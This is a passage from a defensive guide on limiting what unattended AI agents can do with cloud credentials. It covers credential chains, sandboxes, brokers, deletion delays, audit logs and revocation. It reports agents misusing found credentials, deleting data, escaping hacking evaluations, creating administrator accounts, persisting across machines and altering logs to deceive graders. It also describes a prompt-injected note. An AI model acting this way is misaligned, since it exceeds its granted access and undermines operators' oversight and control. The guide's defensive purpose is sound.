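The environment variable `AZURE_TOKEN_CREDENTIALS` shortens the chain of ten credential sources that Azure's library tries. According to Microsoft, `prod` limits the chain to sources meant for deployed software, `dev` limits it to developer logins, and the name of a single credential limits it to that one. In Microsoft's hypothetical case of the failed managed identity, `prod` would have kept the library from using the developer's login. With `prod`, the library still first tries environment variables that can describe another application's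 principal, but the value `ManagedIdentityCredential` excludes those too.

If nobody sets the variable, the library normally searches the full chain. A developer can instead create the credential so that it requires the variable to hold a supported value. But `AzureCliCredential` is also a supported value, so the program would still start if someone changed the variable to that. Specifying the credential in code, as Microsoft advises for deployed software, avoids this. Microsoft's sample also includes the managed identity's identifier, which matters on a machine with several managed identities.

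Aspire, a Microsoft toolkit for building cloud applications, now makes this choice for its users. Aspire's *Default Azure credential* explains that version 13.2 stopped using the full chain by default. When Aspire deploys a program to Azure Container Apps or Azure App Service, it sets the variable to `ManagedIdentityCredential`. If the variable is missing, Aspire uses managed identity if `AZURE_CLIENT_ID` is set. Otherwise, it treats the machine as a developer's and tries only developer logins.

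Under that last rule, Aspire would treat a server that has neither variable as a laptop, skip the server's managed identity and use Reyes's login if it found one. So anyone who runs an Aspire program on an ordinary virtual machine should set the variable by hand.

On AWS, a developer can pass a specific credentials provider to each client. In the earlier example, where Reyes's keys were in the environment variables, a Java program could avoid them with `ProfileCredentialsProvider.create("staging")`, because the client would then use only the staging profile. Google's C++ library also accepts an explicit credential in place of its default search. Google Cloud's sample loads a service account's key from a file, which fixes the identity but leaves the key where other programs may be able to read it.

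Specifying a credential source doesn't guarantee which principal the program will act as. If someone has pasted Reyes's keys into the "staging" profile, the program will act as Reyes. A setting in code also covers only that code, and an agent may write its next script without it. `AZURE_TOKEN_CREDENTIALS` applies to every script that uses the default Azure credential chain, but it doesn't stop an agent from choosing another credential explicitly or running the Azure command line, which has its own login.

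### Checking the account before the first deletion

A program can catch a mislabelled profile by asking the provider which principal the credential belongs to. AWS's *GetCallerIdentity* request returns the account and details of the user or role. It requires no permissions and works even if an administrator has explicitly denied it, because AWS returns the same information when it refuses access. So even an account as restricted as staging-cleaner can run the check.

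Some tools can make the comparison themselves. HashiCorp's Terraform creates and deletes cloud resources according to written configuration. CodegeassBala's post on HashiCorp's forum, *How can I verify which AWS account CDKTF/Terraform is targeting during plan?*, described how Terraform targets whichever account is logged in if the configuration doesn't specify an AWS provider, the component that sends requests to AWS. A reply recommended the option `allowed_account_ids`, which lists the permitted accounts. The provider fails to start if the credentials belong to any other account.

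The reply also showed how to write such a check by hand. Terraform orders its steps by the dependencies between them, so the resources have to depend on the check. Otherwise, Terraform may start planning changes before it has checked the account.

The table shows what these checks would do in the nightly clean-up. The first check compares only the account, and the second also compares the user or role.

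| What happens | Account check | Account and principal check |
|---|---|---|
| The library picks up Reyes's production keys | Stops the job | Stops the job |
| The library picks up a colleague's personal login for staging | Passes | Stops the job |
| The check runs as staging-cleaner, and a later script uses Reyes's keys | Passes | Passes |
| A note in the queue asks for another team's volume | Passes | Passes |

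Neither check helps with the note, because the agent has the right identity. The later script is a problem because a check covers only the credential that it uses. Let c be the credential used for the check, c′ the one used for the deletion, and p(c) the principal to which c belongs. The check establishes that

p(c) = staging-cleaner,

but the deletion is safe from a wrong identity only if p(c′) = staging-cleaner. That follows when c and c′ are the same credential.

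Credentials can differ even within one program. In a Java sample from AWS, one client reads storage with a profile called "s3-readonly", while another uses "dynamodb-admin" for a database. Checking the identity through the storage client would not show which identity the database client uses. Similarly, Terraform can keep its record of existing resources in an AWS storage bucket, and HashiCorp documents separate credentials and a separate `allowed_account_ids` list for that bucket.

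The check is therefore most useful inside the tool that deletes volumes, where it can use the same credential as the deletion. It adds one request, and somebody has to keep the expected account up to date. On Google Cloud, the tool should also check the project, since a command can use staging-cleaner's credential but target production. Even then, an agent with a shell can bypass the tool by writing its own script.

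### A container with nothing else to find

If Reyes's key isn't available on the machine, such a script can't use it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* shows how to run an agent in a container with only the folders it needs, leaving out directories such as `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh`. The project folder may need cleaning too. Anthropic lists about a dozen kinds of file to remove or leave out, including `.env` files, package registry logins and private keys, because an agent with read-only access to the code can still read a password stored next to it.

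Removing these files doesn't remove the machine's attached identity. In Anthropic's sample configuration, the container has no network connection and reaches other systems only through a proxy on the host, so it can't reach the metadata server unless the proxy forwards requests there. The AWS library for Java has a weaker safeguard, the `aws.disableEc2Metadata` setting, which stops the library from looking up the machine's role but doesn't stop other programs on the machine from requesting the role's credentials.

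A sandbox on a laptop may allow more access than its user expects. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read credential files by default, according to the programming blog Arrange Act Assert. Since version 2.1.187, users have been able to list files that sandboxed commands may not read and variables to remove before each command, but this doesn't protect anything they leave off the list.

Removing credentials can also break tools that need them. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, describes tools that stop working because Codex's filter has removed `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The tools report only "authentication failed", without mentioning the filter. An agent may treat this error as another obstacle and look for a different login, so removing only some credentials could encourage the behaviour it was meant to prevent. The launcher should supply the intended credential, along with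 a note to the agent that the others were removed deliberately.

Stronger isolation can slow the work down. Ordinary containers add little overhead, but they share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. gVisor adds a layer between the container and the kernel. According to Anthropic, this has almost no effect on pure computation but can make work that opens and closes many files 10 to 200 times slower. The clean-up agent mostly sends network requests, so gVisor would probably slow it only a little.

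A clean container doesn't protect credentials that the agent can reach elsewhere. In the GitHub case at Anthropic, the model found its colleague's token on an internal system, not on its own disk. A clean container would have prevented this only if it had also blocked access to that system.

### Credentials for one task

If Reyes's key had expired an hour after she repaired the production fault, it would have been useless to an agent that found it months later. Short lifetimes partly make up for people forgetting to delete old keys.

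*Agent Authenticator* describes a design in which a cloud agent's key for a service lasts for one task. On a laptop, the key lasts until the person's mandate expires or somebody revokes it. When a session moves from the laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new key and a mandate no wider than the original, so the laptop's key never leaves the laptop.

Hartman proposes even shorter credential lifetimes in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*. In one example, an agent that monitors a company's systems needs access to AWS metrics, a database, a ticket system and a chat service. It requests a new credential for each action instead of holding four permanent ones. The metrics token is read-only and expires after 60 seconds.

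A sixty-second token is still valid long enough for a deletion like the one at PocketOS. For destructive work, a token's permissions matter more than its lifetime, and a person or system still has to decide which permissions the task needs.

The agent also needs a way to obtain its first temporary credential. If the launcher gives it a permanent password for this, that password must itself be protected. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one solution that uses Vault, HashiCorp's store for secrets. Vault now accepts the cryptographic identity that a platform can give a running program under the SPIFFE standard, so the agent can exchange that identity for access to the store without a separate password.

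### Brokers that keep the key

A credential broker holds the credential outside the agent's environment and adds it to the agent's requests there, so the agent can't copy or leak it. This isn't yet standard practice. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that agent software still handles secrets in an ad hoc way.

The simplest broker is a proxy. The agent sends a request without a credential, and the proxy adds one and forwards the request. It can also check the request first. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes such a proxy for Git in the web version of Claude Code. The agent has a credential that works only with the proxy, which checks, for example, that the agent is sending code to the permitted branch. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after these checks pass.

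Most services use HTTPS, which makes a general-purpose proxy harder to build because the proxy can't add a credential to an encrypted request. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic and encrypt it again, which works only if the agent's container trusts the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. Anthropic's alternative is a dedicated tool that makes the authenticated call itself, but developers then need a tool for each service.

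Docker, which makes container software, sells a broker of the first kind. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that its sandboxes contain only a placeholder such as "proxy-managed", and that a proxy on the host replaces it with the real credential. Docker suggests getting the GitHub credential from the command `gh auth token`, which supplies the developer's own login. GitHub therefore still attributes the agent's pull requests to her, even though the broker hides her token from the agent.

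The broker can also supply the wrong credential. Docker makes service secrets available to every sandbox by default, but an administrator can store a narrower secret for one sandbox, which takes precedence. If she later removes it, Docker goes back to the shared secret, and the agent continues with whatever access that secret gives. A cloud library similarly moves to the next credential in its chain when someone deletes the first.

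### SUDP

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter protocol, in which a person must approve the exact operation before the broker can use a secret. A component called the custodian stores the encrypted secrets. An authorised call takes five steps.

1. The agent makes its usual call, with a reference in place of the secret. The reference identifies a stored credential but gives no access by itself.
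2. The software in between turns the call into a precise description, o. It covers the credential, the method, a digest of the content and every field that affects what the call can do, as well as an expiry time and a maximum number of uses. The custodian adds a random value, r, that works only once.
3. The person's device displays o. If she approves, her passkey (a login key that stays in her device) signs

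   β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)),

   where H is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of its input, and ‖ joins pieces of data. The same approval produces a key, W, which her device sends to the custodian over a protected channel.
4. The custodian uses up r, checks the expiry time, recomputes β from the description it received and verifies the signature. If anyone has changed o since she approved it, the signature doesn't match.
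5. The custodian uses W to unlock its store, makes the call with the secret and returns only the result to the agent.

A thief who copies the custodian's disk still needs W to read the secrets. Yu and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the protocol has six of the seven security properties they define. The seventh, protection against an intruder who can read the custodian's memory, requires special hardware. The proof also assumes that o includes every field that affects the operation's authority. If o left out the project in a Google Cloud command, for instance, the administrator could approve a deletion in staging and get one in production.

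In tests on a single machine, a call through the protocol took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. Yu and colleagues ran each operation 100 times and simulated the passkey in software. The cryptography added little delay, but the measurements exclude the time a person needs to read and approve a request. The researchers leave the burden of approval under realistic workloads to future research.

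For low-risk, repeated operations, the person can sign a standing grant, which allows any number of uses until it expires. The unattended clean-up agent would need something like this.

### Agyn

*Agyn* describes a platform that relies on separation and access rules instead of signing each operation. When a message arrives for an agent, the platform starts a group of containers for that user and task. The tool servers normally hold the secrets, so the agent calls those servers without sending a credential.

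The platform also gives each running agent its own certificate and deletes it when the agent stops, which by default happens after five idle minutes. Services on the platform use the certificate to identify the agent, and the agent can contact only the services that the platform's rules explicitly allow. The rules cover access to services, so they don't establish whether a particular database query is appropriate for the task.

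Agyn keeps an agent's files longer than its identities. The agent's storage volume remains after the containers stop, and the platform reattaches it for the next session. If the agent saves a token there, it may find the token in a later session.

The published evaluation is a table that compares Agyn with four other platforms on seven features, and only Agyn has all seven. The company that makes Agyn compiled the table, and a dash in it can mean either partial or unknown support. The paper reports no attacks on the system and no speed measurements. Its claim that even a compromised model can't leak credentials is plausible for secrets that stay inside a tool server's container, but nobody has published a test of it.

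Independent evidence is also scarce for other designs. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype local broker that restricts web requests and remote logins, and a plan to test it against prompt injection and misuse.

### When the broker is the weak point

A broker uses its own authority on an agent's behalf, so it can become a confused deputy itself. Suppose the administrator signs a standing grant that allows staging-cleaner to delete any volume in staging. If the agent follows the colleague's note and asks to delete another team's volume, the grant covers the request and the custodian deletes the volume, even though the agent never sees the credential.

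Hartman argues that an attacker who takes over the monitoring agent gets only one token, because the credentials for the database and the other services don't exist yet. However, the hijacked agent can still request them under its own identity. In Hartman's design, the broker compares requests with the agent's usual behaviour but approves low-risk ones automatically, and an injected instruction to read the wrong table may look like the agent's normal work. A person must approve destructive actions at the time, which would keep the nightly agent from deleting anything.

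Storing many secrets together also makes them an attractive target. Hartman cites the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for AI services. The attackers stole cloud credentials, API keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities.

Hartman would split the broker into two parts, one that approves requests but holds no credentials and another that issues credentials but can't approve requests. This would keep an attacker who controls only the first part from obtaining keys. The split would help less if the attacker copied long-lived keys from the second part, because services that accept those keys don't check whether the broker approved their use.

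SUDP's encrypted store protects better against copying, but a standing grant weakens that protection. The custodian must keep W until the grant expires, and W unlocks the whole store, not just staging-cleaner's credential. An intruder who reads the custodian's memory during a month-long grant could therefore obtain every secret in the store.

The protocol also lets a person approve a list of operations with one signature. The administrator could review the unused volumes each afternoon and sign a list of deletions that expires the next morning. The colleague's note couldn't add a volume to the list after she had signed it, and the custodian would keep W for hours instead of weeks. But she would have to do this every working day, and a server might start using one of the volumes between her approval and two o'clock.

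## Limits, records and recovery when nobody is watching

Suppose the identity check passes, but the agent's next script still uses Reyes's key. The storage service accepts the key, and nobody will look at the job until morning. The damage depends on which actions the service allows with that key and how many of them the company can undo.

### Rules outside the model

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a "reference monitor", a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. Programs must not be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify that it works.

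Li and colleagues applied these criteria to coding agents and concluded that rules written in a prompt meet none of them. If the prompt forbids deleting production volumes and the model requests a deletion anyway, the prompt can't block the request. Text that the agent reads later may change how the model applies the rule, and the rule may disappear when the agent condenses a long conversation. And nobody can establish by inspecting a model that it will always obey.

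Rules in code can fail the first criterion too. In Li and colleagues' experiments, coding agents checked access in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused still went through the shell. One permission monitor was a model that received text the agent controlled.

Prompts can still make bad behaviour much rarer. OpenAI measured how often its models attacked infrastructure outside their task during hacking evaluations. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from its commercial products. These results are preliminary, apply to OpenAI's own products, and don't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software. A lower rate also doesn't reduce the damage when an agent does delete data.

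A cloud service's own permission check comes much closer to Anderson's monitor, because the agent can't edit it and every request to the service has to pass through it. The system isn't simple, but an administrator can test a particular rule by sending a request the rule should block. But even a perfect monitor would let the agent delete production volumes with Reyes's key, because she has permission to delete them. To stop the agent, the service needs a rule that applies even to people who normally have that permission.

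### Limits at the receiving service

Many companies keep staging and production in separate cloud accounts. On AWS, a principal in one account can't use another account's resources unless the other account allows it. So if the clean-up agent acts as staging-cleaner and requests a production volume, the request fails. The separation doesn't help if the agent uses Reyes's key, because that key belongs to the production account.

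An organisation-wide denial does help. AWS lets a company set rules above its individual accounts, called service control policies, and a denial there overrides any permission below it. If D is the set of denied actions, a credential c that used to permit P(c) now permits only

P(c) \ D.

The company could block everyone except a special repair role from deleting production volumes. Reyes would take on that role when her job required it, ideally by logging in with a physical security key. If her stored key were enough, an agent that found it could take on the role too. AWS exempts the organisation's management account from these policies, so that account's credentials need particular care.

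A service can also accept a credential only from approved networks. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes such a setting for organisations, which applies to access tokens as well as people. The setting stops someone from using a copied token outside those networks, but it doesn't stop an agent from using the token on a machine inside them.

The table shows how these limits would affect three mistakes by the clean-up agent.

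| Request | Separate accounts | Organisation-wide denial | Network rule on production |
|---|---|---|---|
| staging-cleaner asks to delete a production volume | Refused | Refused | Refused if the machine's network isn't approved |
| The agent asks to delete one with Reyes's key | Allowed | Refused | Refused if the machine's network isn't approved |
| The agent follows the note and deletes another team's staging volume | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

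An agent that is refused an action may try another credential, so the limits must hold for every credential it could plausibly reach.

### Credentials that didn't work at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face tested such limits against very persistent agents from OpenAI's hacking evaluations. The agents had obtained many valid credentials. According to OpenAI, one agent presented a production machine's temporary credentials to Hugging Face's cluster. The cluster accepted them and let the agent read the records of that machine and its pod, but refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

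Token Security's *AI Agents on the Loose* (2026) reports two more examples. Some AWS keys were valid for Hugging Face's cloud but couldn't change anything there, and a database rejected credentials because they came from an unapproved source. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the intruder took cloud and cluster credentials, but mentions neither example. Token Security sells identity security for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this lesson, though OpenAI's example supports it too.

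Other credentials in the incident had far too much authority. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) describes one with full administrative rights that several clusters shared. Hugging Face says the agent used it to gain control of two clusters within one second. OpenAI says the agent had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and created a privileged pod in another. Token Security reports that Hugging Face has since given each cluster its own credential.

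The network limits protected Hugging Face's code repositories only until the agents obtained credentials for the company's private network. A network rule is weaker when the intruder or careless agent it is meant to stop can also access the credential for joining the network.

A later check limited what the agents could do with the code. They had permission to change some internal repositories and opened a pull request aimed at the system that builds the company's software. trackr.live reports that a policy on what this system could execute blocked malicious changes to its build scripts. OpenAI adds that the pull request triggered an automated run, but nobody merged it and nothing reached production.

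The incident is good evidence that a service can contain an agent even when it holds a valid credential. We can infer little about how often this works, because the agents needed only a few powerful credentials to get around the refusals. OpenAI had trained the main model in the incident for persistence and removed the usual safeguards, so an ordinary clean-up agent would probably give up sooner.

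### Making deletion reversible

With delayed deletion, the service makes a volume unavailable at once but keeps the data for a set time. An agent can still delete a volume under the wrong identity, but somebody can reverse the deletion if they notice in time. The delay therefore has to be longer than the longest period when nobody is likely to look.

Railway's 48-hour recovery window could be too short for a weekend job. If the agent deleted a volume at 2 a.m. on Saturday, the deletion would become final at 2 a.m. on Monday, before most offices open. A week would be safer and, for staging volumes, would take little extra storage. A company may have less freedom to delay deleting personal data that the law requires it to erase promptly.

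A credential that lets an agent delete a volume shouldn't also let it shorten the deletion delay or empty the recycle bin. Otherwise, an agent trying to free space could treat the retained copies as clutter and remove them.

Backups need a similar separation. Let K be the set of credentials within the agent's reach. The combined permissions

⋃ P(c), for all c in K,

should not include both deleting the data and deleting its backup. It isn't enough to check each credential alone, because an agent could use staging-cleaner for one deletion and Reyes's key for the other. A backup service in a separate account can copy the data from production, so that no production credential needs access to the copies. Some storage services also offer a retention lock, which stops even the account's owner from deleting a copy before a fixed date.

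PocketOS's recovery supports this arrangement, since its database survived in disaster backups that Railway kept at another site. This is only one case, but the protection doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. The owner still loses whatever changed after the last backup, and should practise restoring from one before an emergency.

Neither measure can undo a disclosure. If the agent sends customer records to the wrong person, the company can't make that person forget them.

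### Limits on speed and spending

A rate limit restricts how many actions a principal can carry out in a given time. Suppose the service enforces a gap of g minutes between deletions, and T minutes pass from the first wrong deletion until the company has blocked the credential. The number of wrong deletions is at most

1 + T / g.

If the agent has to wait six minutes between deletions and the response takes half an hour, it can delete no more than six volumes. Without a limit, it might delete all four hundred in the first minute. The slower pace matters little for an unattended job, as long as the job finishes by morning.

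The service has to apply rate limits by account or resource as well as by credential, because otherwise an agent that switches keys could get a new allowance. Rate limits also don't prevent a single large mistake, such as deleting the one volume that holds the production database.

Spending limits work the same way for an agent that starts expensive machines or makes payments. But on the large cloud platforms, a budget usually sends a warning and lets the spending continue. Li and colleagues found that resource quotas were largely missing inside agents too, where processing tokens of text also costs money.

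A refused request should trigger an alert. On 4 July, heavy use by OpenAI's agents brought down an internal software server, and the investigation uncovered accounts and programs that the agents had set up there. A quota might have kept the server running and delayed the discovery, unless it had also alerted someone when the agents tried to exceed it.

### Holding irreversible actions until morning

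An unattended agent can do reversible work overnight without approval and queue the rest. The clean-up agent could detach unused volumes, which can be reattached, but wait to delete them permanently until the administrator has reviewed the list.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. A queue lets someone intervene without having to stay awake while the agent runs. Before anything permanent happens, the administrator sees the account and the number of volumes, which would have alerted her if she had done the job by hand.

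The deferral has to be enforced through permissions. If either the agent's own credential or Reyes's can delete permanently, nothing forces the agent to use the queue. The company could use an organisation-wide denial to reserve permanent deletion for a separate program that acts only on approved entries. That program should check again that each volume is still unused.

Deciding which actions are reversible takes some thought. An email, a payment and a public post are difficult to take back. A change to a backup schedule can itself be undone, but it may make a later deletion permanent. The service or the tool's developer should classify actions in advance, since an agent that has mistaken production for staging will also misjudge what its action would destroy.

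Deferred approval can prevent an action under the wrong identity if the reviewer notices the error. The argument for it is based on how the mechanism works rather than on measured results. A person who has to approve four hundred items every morning may well start approving them without reading them. It would help to list first the items that differ from a normal night.

### When to stop the job

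On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation, which were using the internal software server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after the outage, and revoked the agents' credentials. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again, and they later got out through a different flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But the later escapes suggest that stopping in June would only have delayed the problem unless OpenAI had also changed the environment more thoroughly.

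The choice can be written as a comparison of expected costs. Let S be the cost of stopping, p the probability that the agent is doing something seriously wrong, and L the loss if it is and continues. Stopping is cheaper when

pL > S.

Suppose one missed clean-up costs $20 in storage, and losing the customer archive would cost $500,000. The job should stop if the chance of that loss is above 0.004%, so almost any unexplained sign is enough reason to stop. If delayed deletion reduces the loss to $2,000 of staff time, the threshold rises to 1%. It is therefore reasonable to let an agent continue through minor anomalies when its actions are reversible.

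Stopping an agent that handles customers' bookings might cost $50,000. With the same potential loss of $500,000, the threshold would be 10%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows p precisely when the decision has to be made, but a company can estimate S and L before it deploys an agent and decide which signals should stop it automatically.

Stopping an agent can also do harm. An agent stopped after moving half the records from one database to another may leave both unusable. Databases avoid this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. Li and colleagues found that agents largely lack transactions. The clean-up job is easy to interrupt because each deletion is independent. For other jobs, the launcher may need safe stopping points, or at least a way to withdraw permission for new changes while the agent finishes or undoes the current one.

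### A record that names more than the credential

Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace an agent's action to a human, check that the action stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. For each tool call, they would record the chain of principals, the operation and its target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the session, and evidence of what prompted the call.

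For the clean-up, a fuller version of the entry that named only Reyes might look like this:

```
time:        2026-11-14 02:00:07
requester:   storage team
agent:       cleanup-agent
run:         run-8841
parent run:  none
principal:   dana.reyes@example.com
credential:  key ID ending 7Q2F
action:      DeleteVolume
resource:    production/vol-7f3a
result:      success
```

The credential line contains an identifier, never the secret itself. The administrator can use the identifier to see which of Reyes's keys to disable, and the run number to find the agent's transcript and any other actions from the same night. If a sub-agent had made the request, the parent run would identify the main agent.

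No single system has all this information. The storage service can record the principal, the credential, the action and the result. The launcher has the identities of the requester, the agent and the run. If the agent's requests go through a proxy, the proxy can record the request number that the service returns, so an investigator can match the proxy's log to the service's log.

The comparison can also reveal a request that avoided the proxy. Let A be the set of deletions that the service attributes to the clean-up machine, and B the set that the proxy recorded. Every entry in

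A \ B

needs an explanation. A script that used Reyes's key directly would appear there, even though the service's log alone contains nothing unusual.

The agent must not be able to edit these records. All three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested loaded a forged entry from their saved transcripts as if the user had written it. OpenAI found that some models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, mostly to deceive automated graders. None of these attempts changed the logs that graders and monitors received. This is evidence for keeping logs outside the agent's environment, though it covers only the attempts that OpenAI found.

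Good records help a company work out what happened after an intrusion. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, and reports that they reconstructed the intrusion in hours instead of days. However, a log can reveal an action only after it has happened, and only if somebody checks the log.

### Alerts that reach someone

Hugging Face's software connected the signs of the intrusion. But trackr.live reports that the software failed to raise the alert's priority or page the on-call team, and much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

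Deciding which events should trigger an alert is harder than sending one. Kubernetes renews service account tokens constantly, and trackr.live warns that if every renewal triggered an alert, security staff would mute it within a day. It recommends looking for mismatches instead, such as a machine requesting a token for a service account that has no pod on that machine. Hugging Face has also added software that flags tokens used from unexpected places, according to Token Security.

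Reyes had used her key on the clean-up machine before, so its use there might not look unusual. A better signal would be that the key, after months idle, was being used to delete volumes at night. An even better one would be a burst of refusals followed by a success under another principal, since it could mean that the agent had searched for a stronger credential.

Even a fast alert can't save a database deleted in nine seconds. Alerts can stop a longer sequence of actions partway, and they do so sooner if the system automatically suspends the credential before waking anyone. If the alarm was false, the administrator can restore access in the morning.

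### Revoking a credential everywhere

Companies often respond to a misused credential by rotating it, which means issuing a new one. According to trackr.live, this isn't the same as revoking the old one, which a service may go on accepting. The difference matters most for signed tokens, because many services check the signature themselves against a stored list of trusted keys, without contacting the issuer each time.

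Suppose the issuer removes a signing key from the list at time r, and a particular service fetches the new list w minutes later. A token that expires at time e works at that service until

min(e, r + w).

If the issuer removes the key at 02:10 and the service updates its list six hours later, a token that expires at 03:00 stops working then, and one that expires at noon stops working at 08:10. Someone who has stolen the signing key can keep making new tokens, so only r + w limits their access. The issuer's log won't list those tokens, because the issuer didn't create them. Each service may have a different w, and according to trackr.live, most companies have probably never written these values down.

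Reyes's stored key is simpler because the service can look it up with each request and refuse it soon after she disables it. Temporary credentials the agent has already obtained with the key may keep working for longer.

An agent can also create new access before anyone revokes its old access. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made, but agents running a different model had already regained administrator access with a signing key that earlier agents had left in shared storage. Revoking only the credential first used in the incident would not have removed those accounts or disabled the key.

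According to Token Security, Hugging Face rotated every credential its infrastructure used, including those in clusters the agent hadn't reached. Rotating them all is disruptive, but it doesn't require a complete record of what the agent copied. When OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of them.

### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

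Stopping the main agent may not stop the work. On Unix, a child process can continue after its parent ends, and it keeps the authority it inherited. Li and colleagues found a related fault in coding agents: a task's identifier referred to a wrapper program rather than the process doing the work, so the agent could report that a task had stopped while the process was still running.

If the clean-up agent had started a sub-agent with Reyes's key, the administrator might close the main agent, see a message that the job had ended, and leave while the sub-agent kept deleting. Running the whole job in one container helps because stopping the container ends every process inside it. But stopping the container doesn't stop a sub-agent on another machine or cancel a deletion the storage service has already accepted. According to trackr.live, the intruding agent's programs at Hugging Face restarted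 themselves across eleven machines, so deleting their pods wouldn't have been enough.

Blocking the credentials before ending the processes is safer. A forgotten sub-agent can then keep sending requests, but the service refuses them, and the refusals show that something is still running. The administrator can keep searching the log for the run number and its child runs until no new entries appear.

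The launcher can also give the main agent and each sub-agent a token that lasts five minutes, and renew these tokens only while the run is active. If the launcher crashes or someone stops the run, every token expires within five minutes, including those of sub-agents that nobody remembered to stop. Reyes's key would not expire, so the administrator still has to disable it herself.
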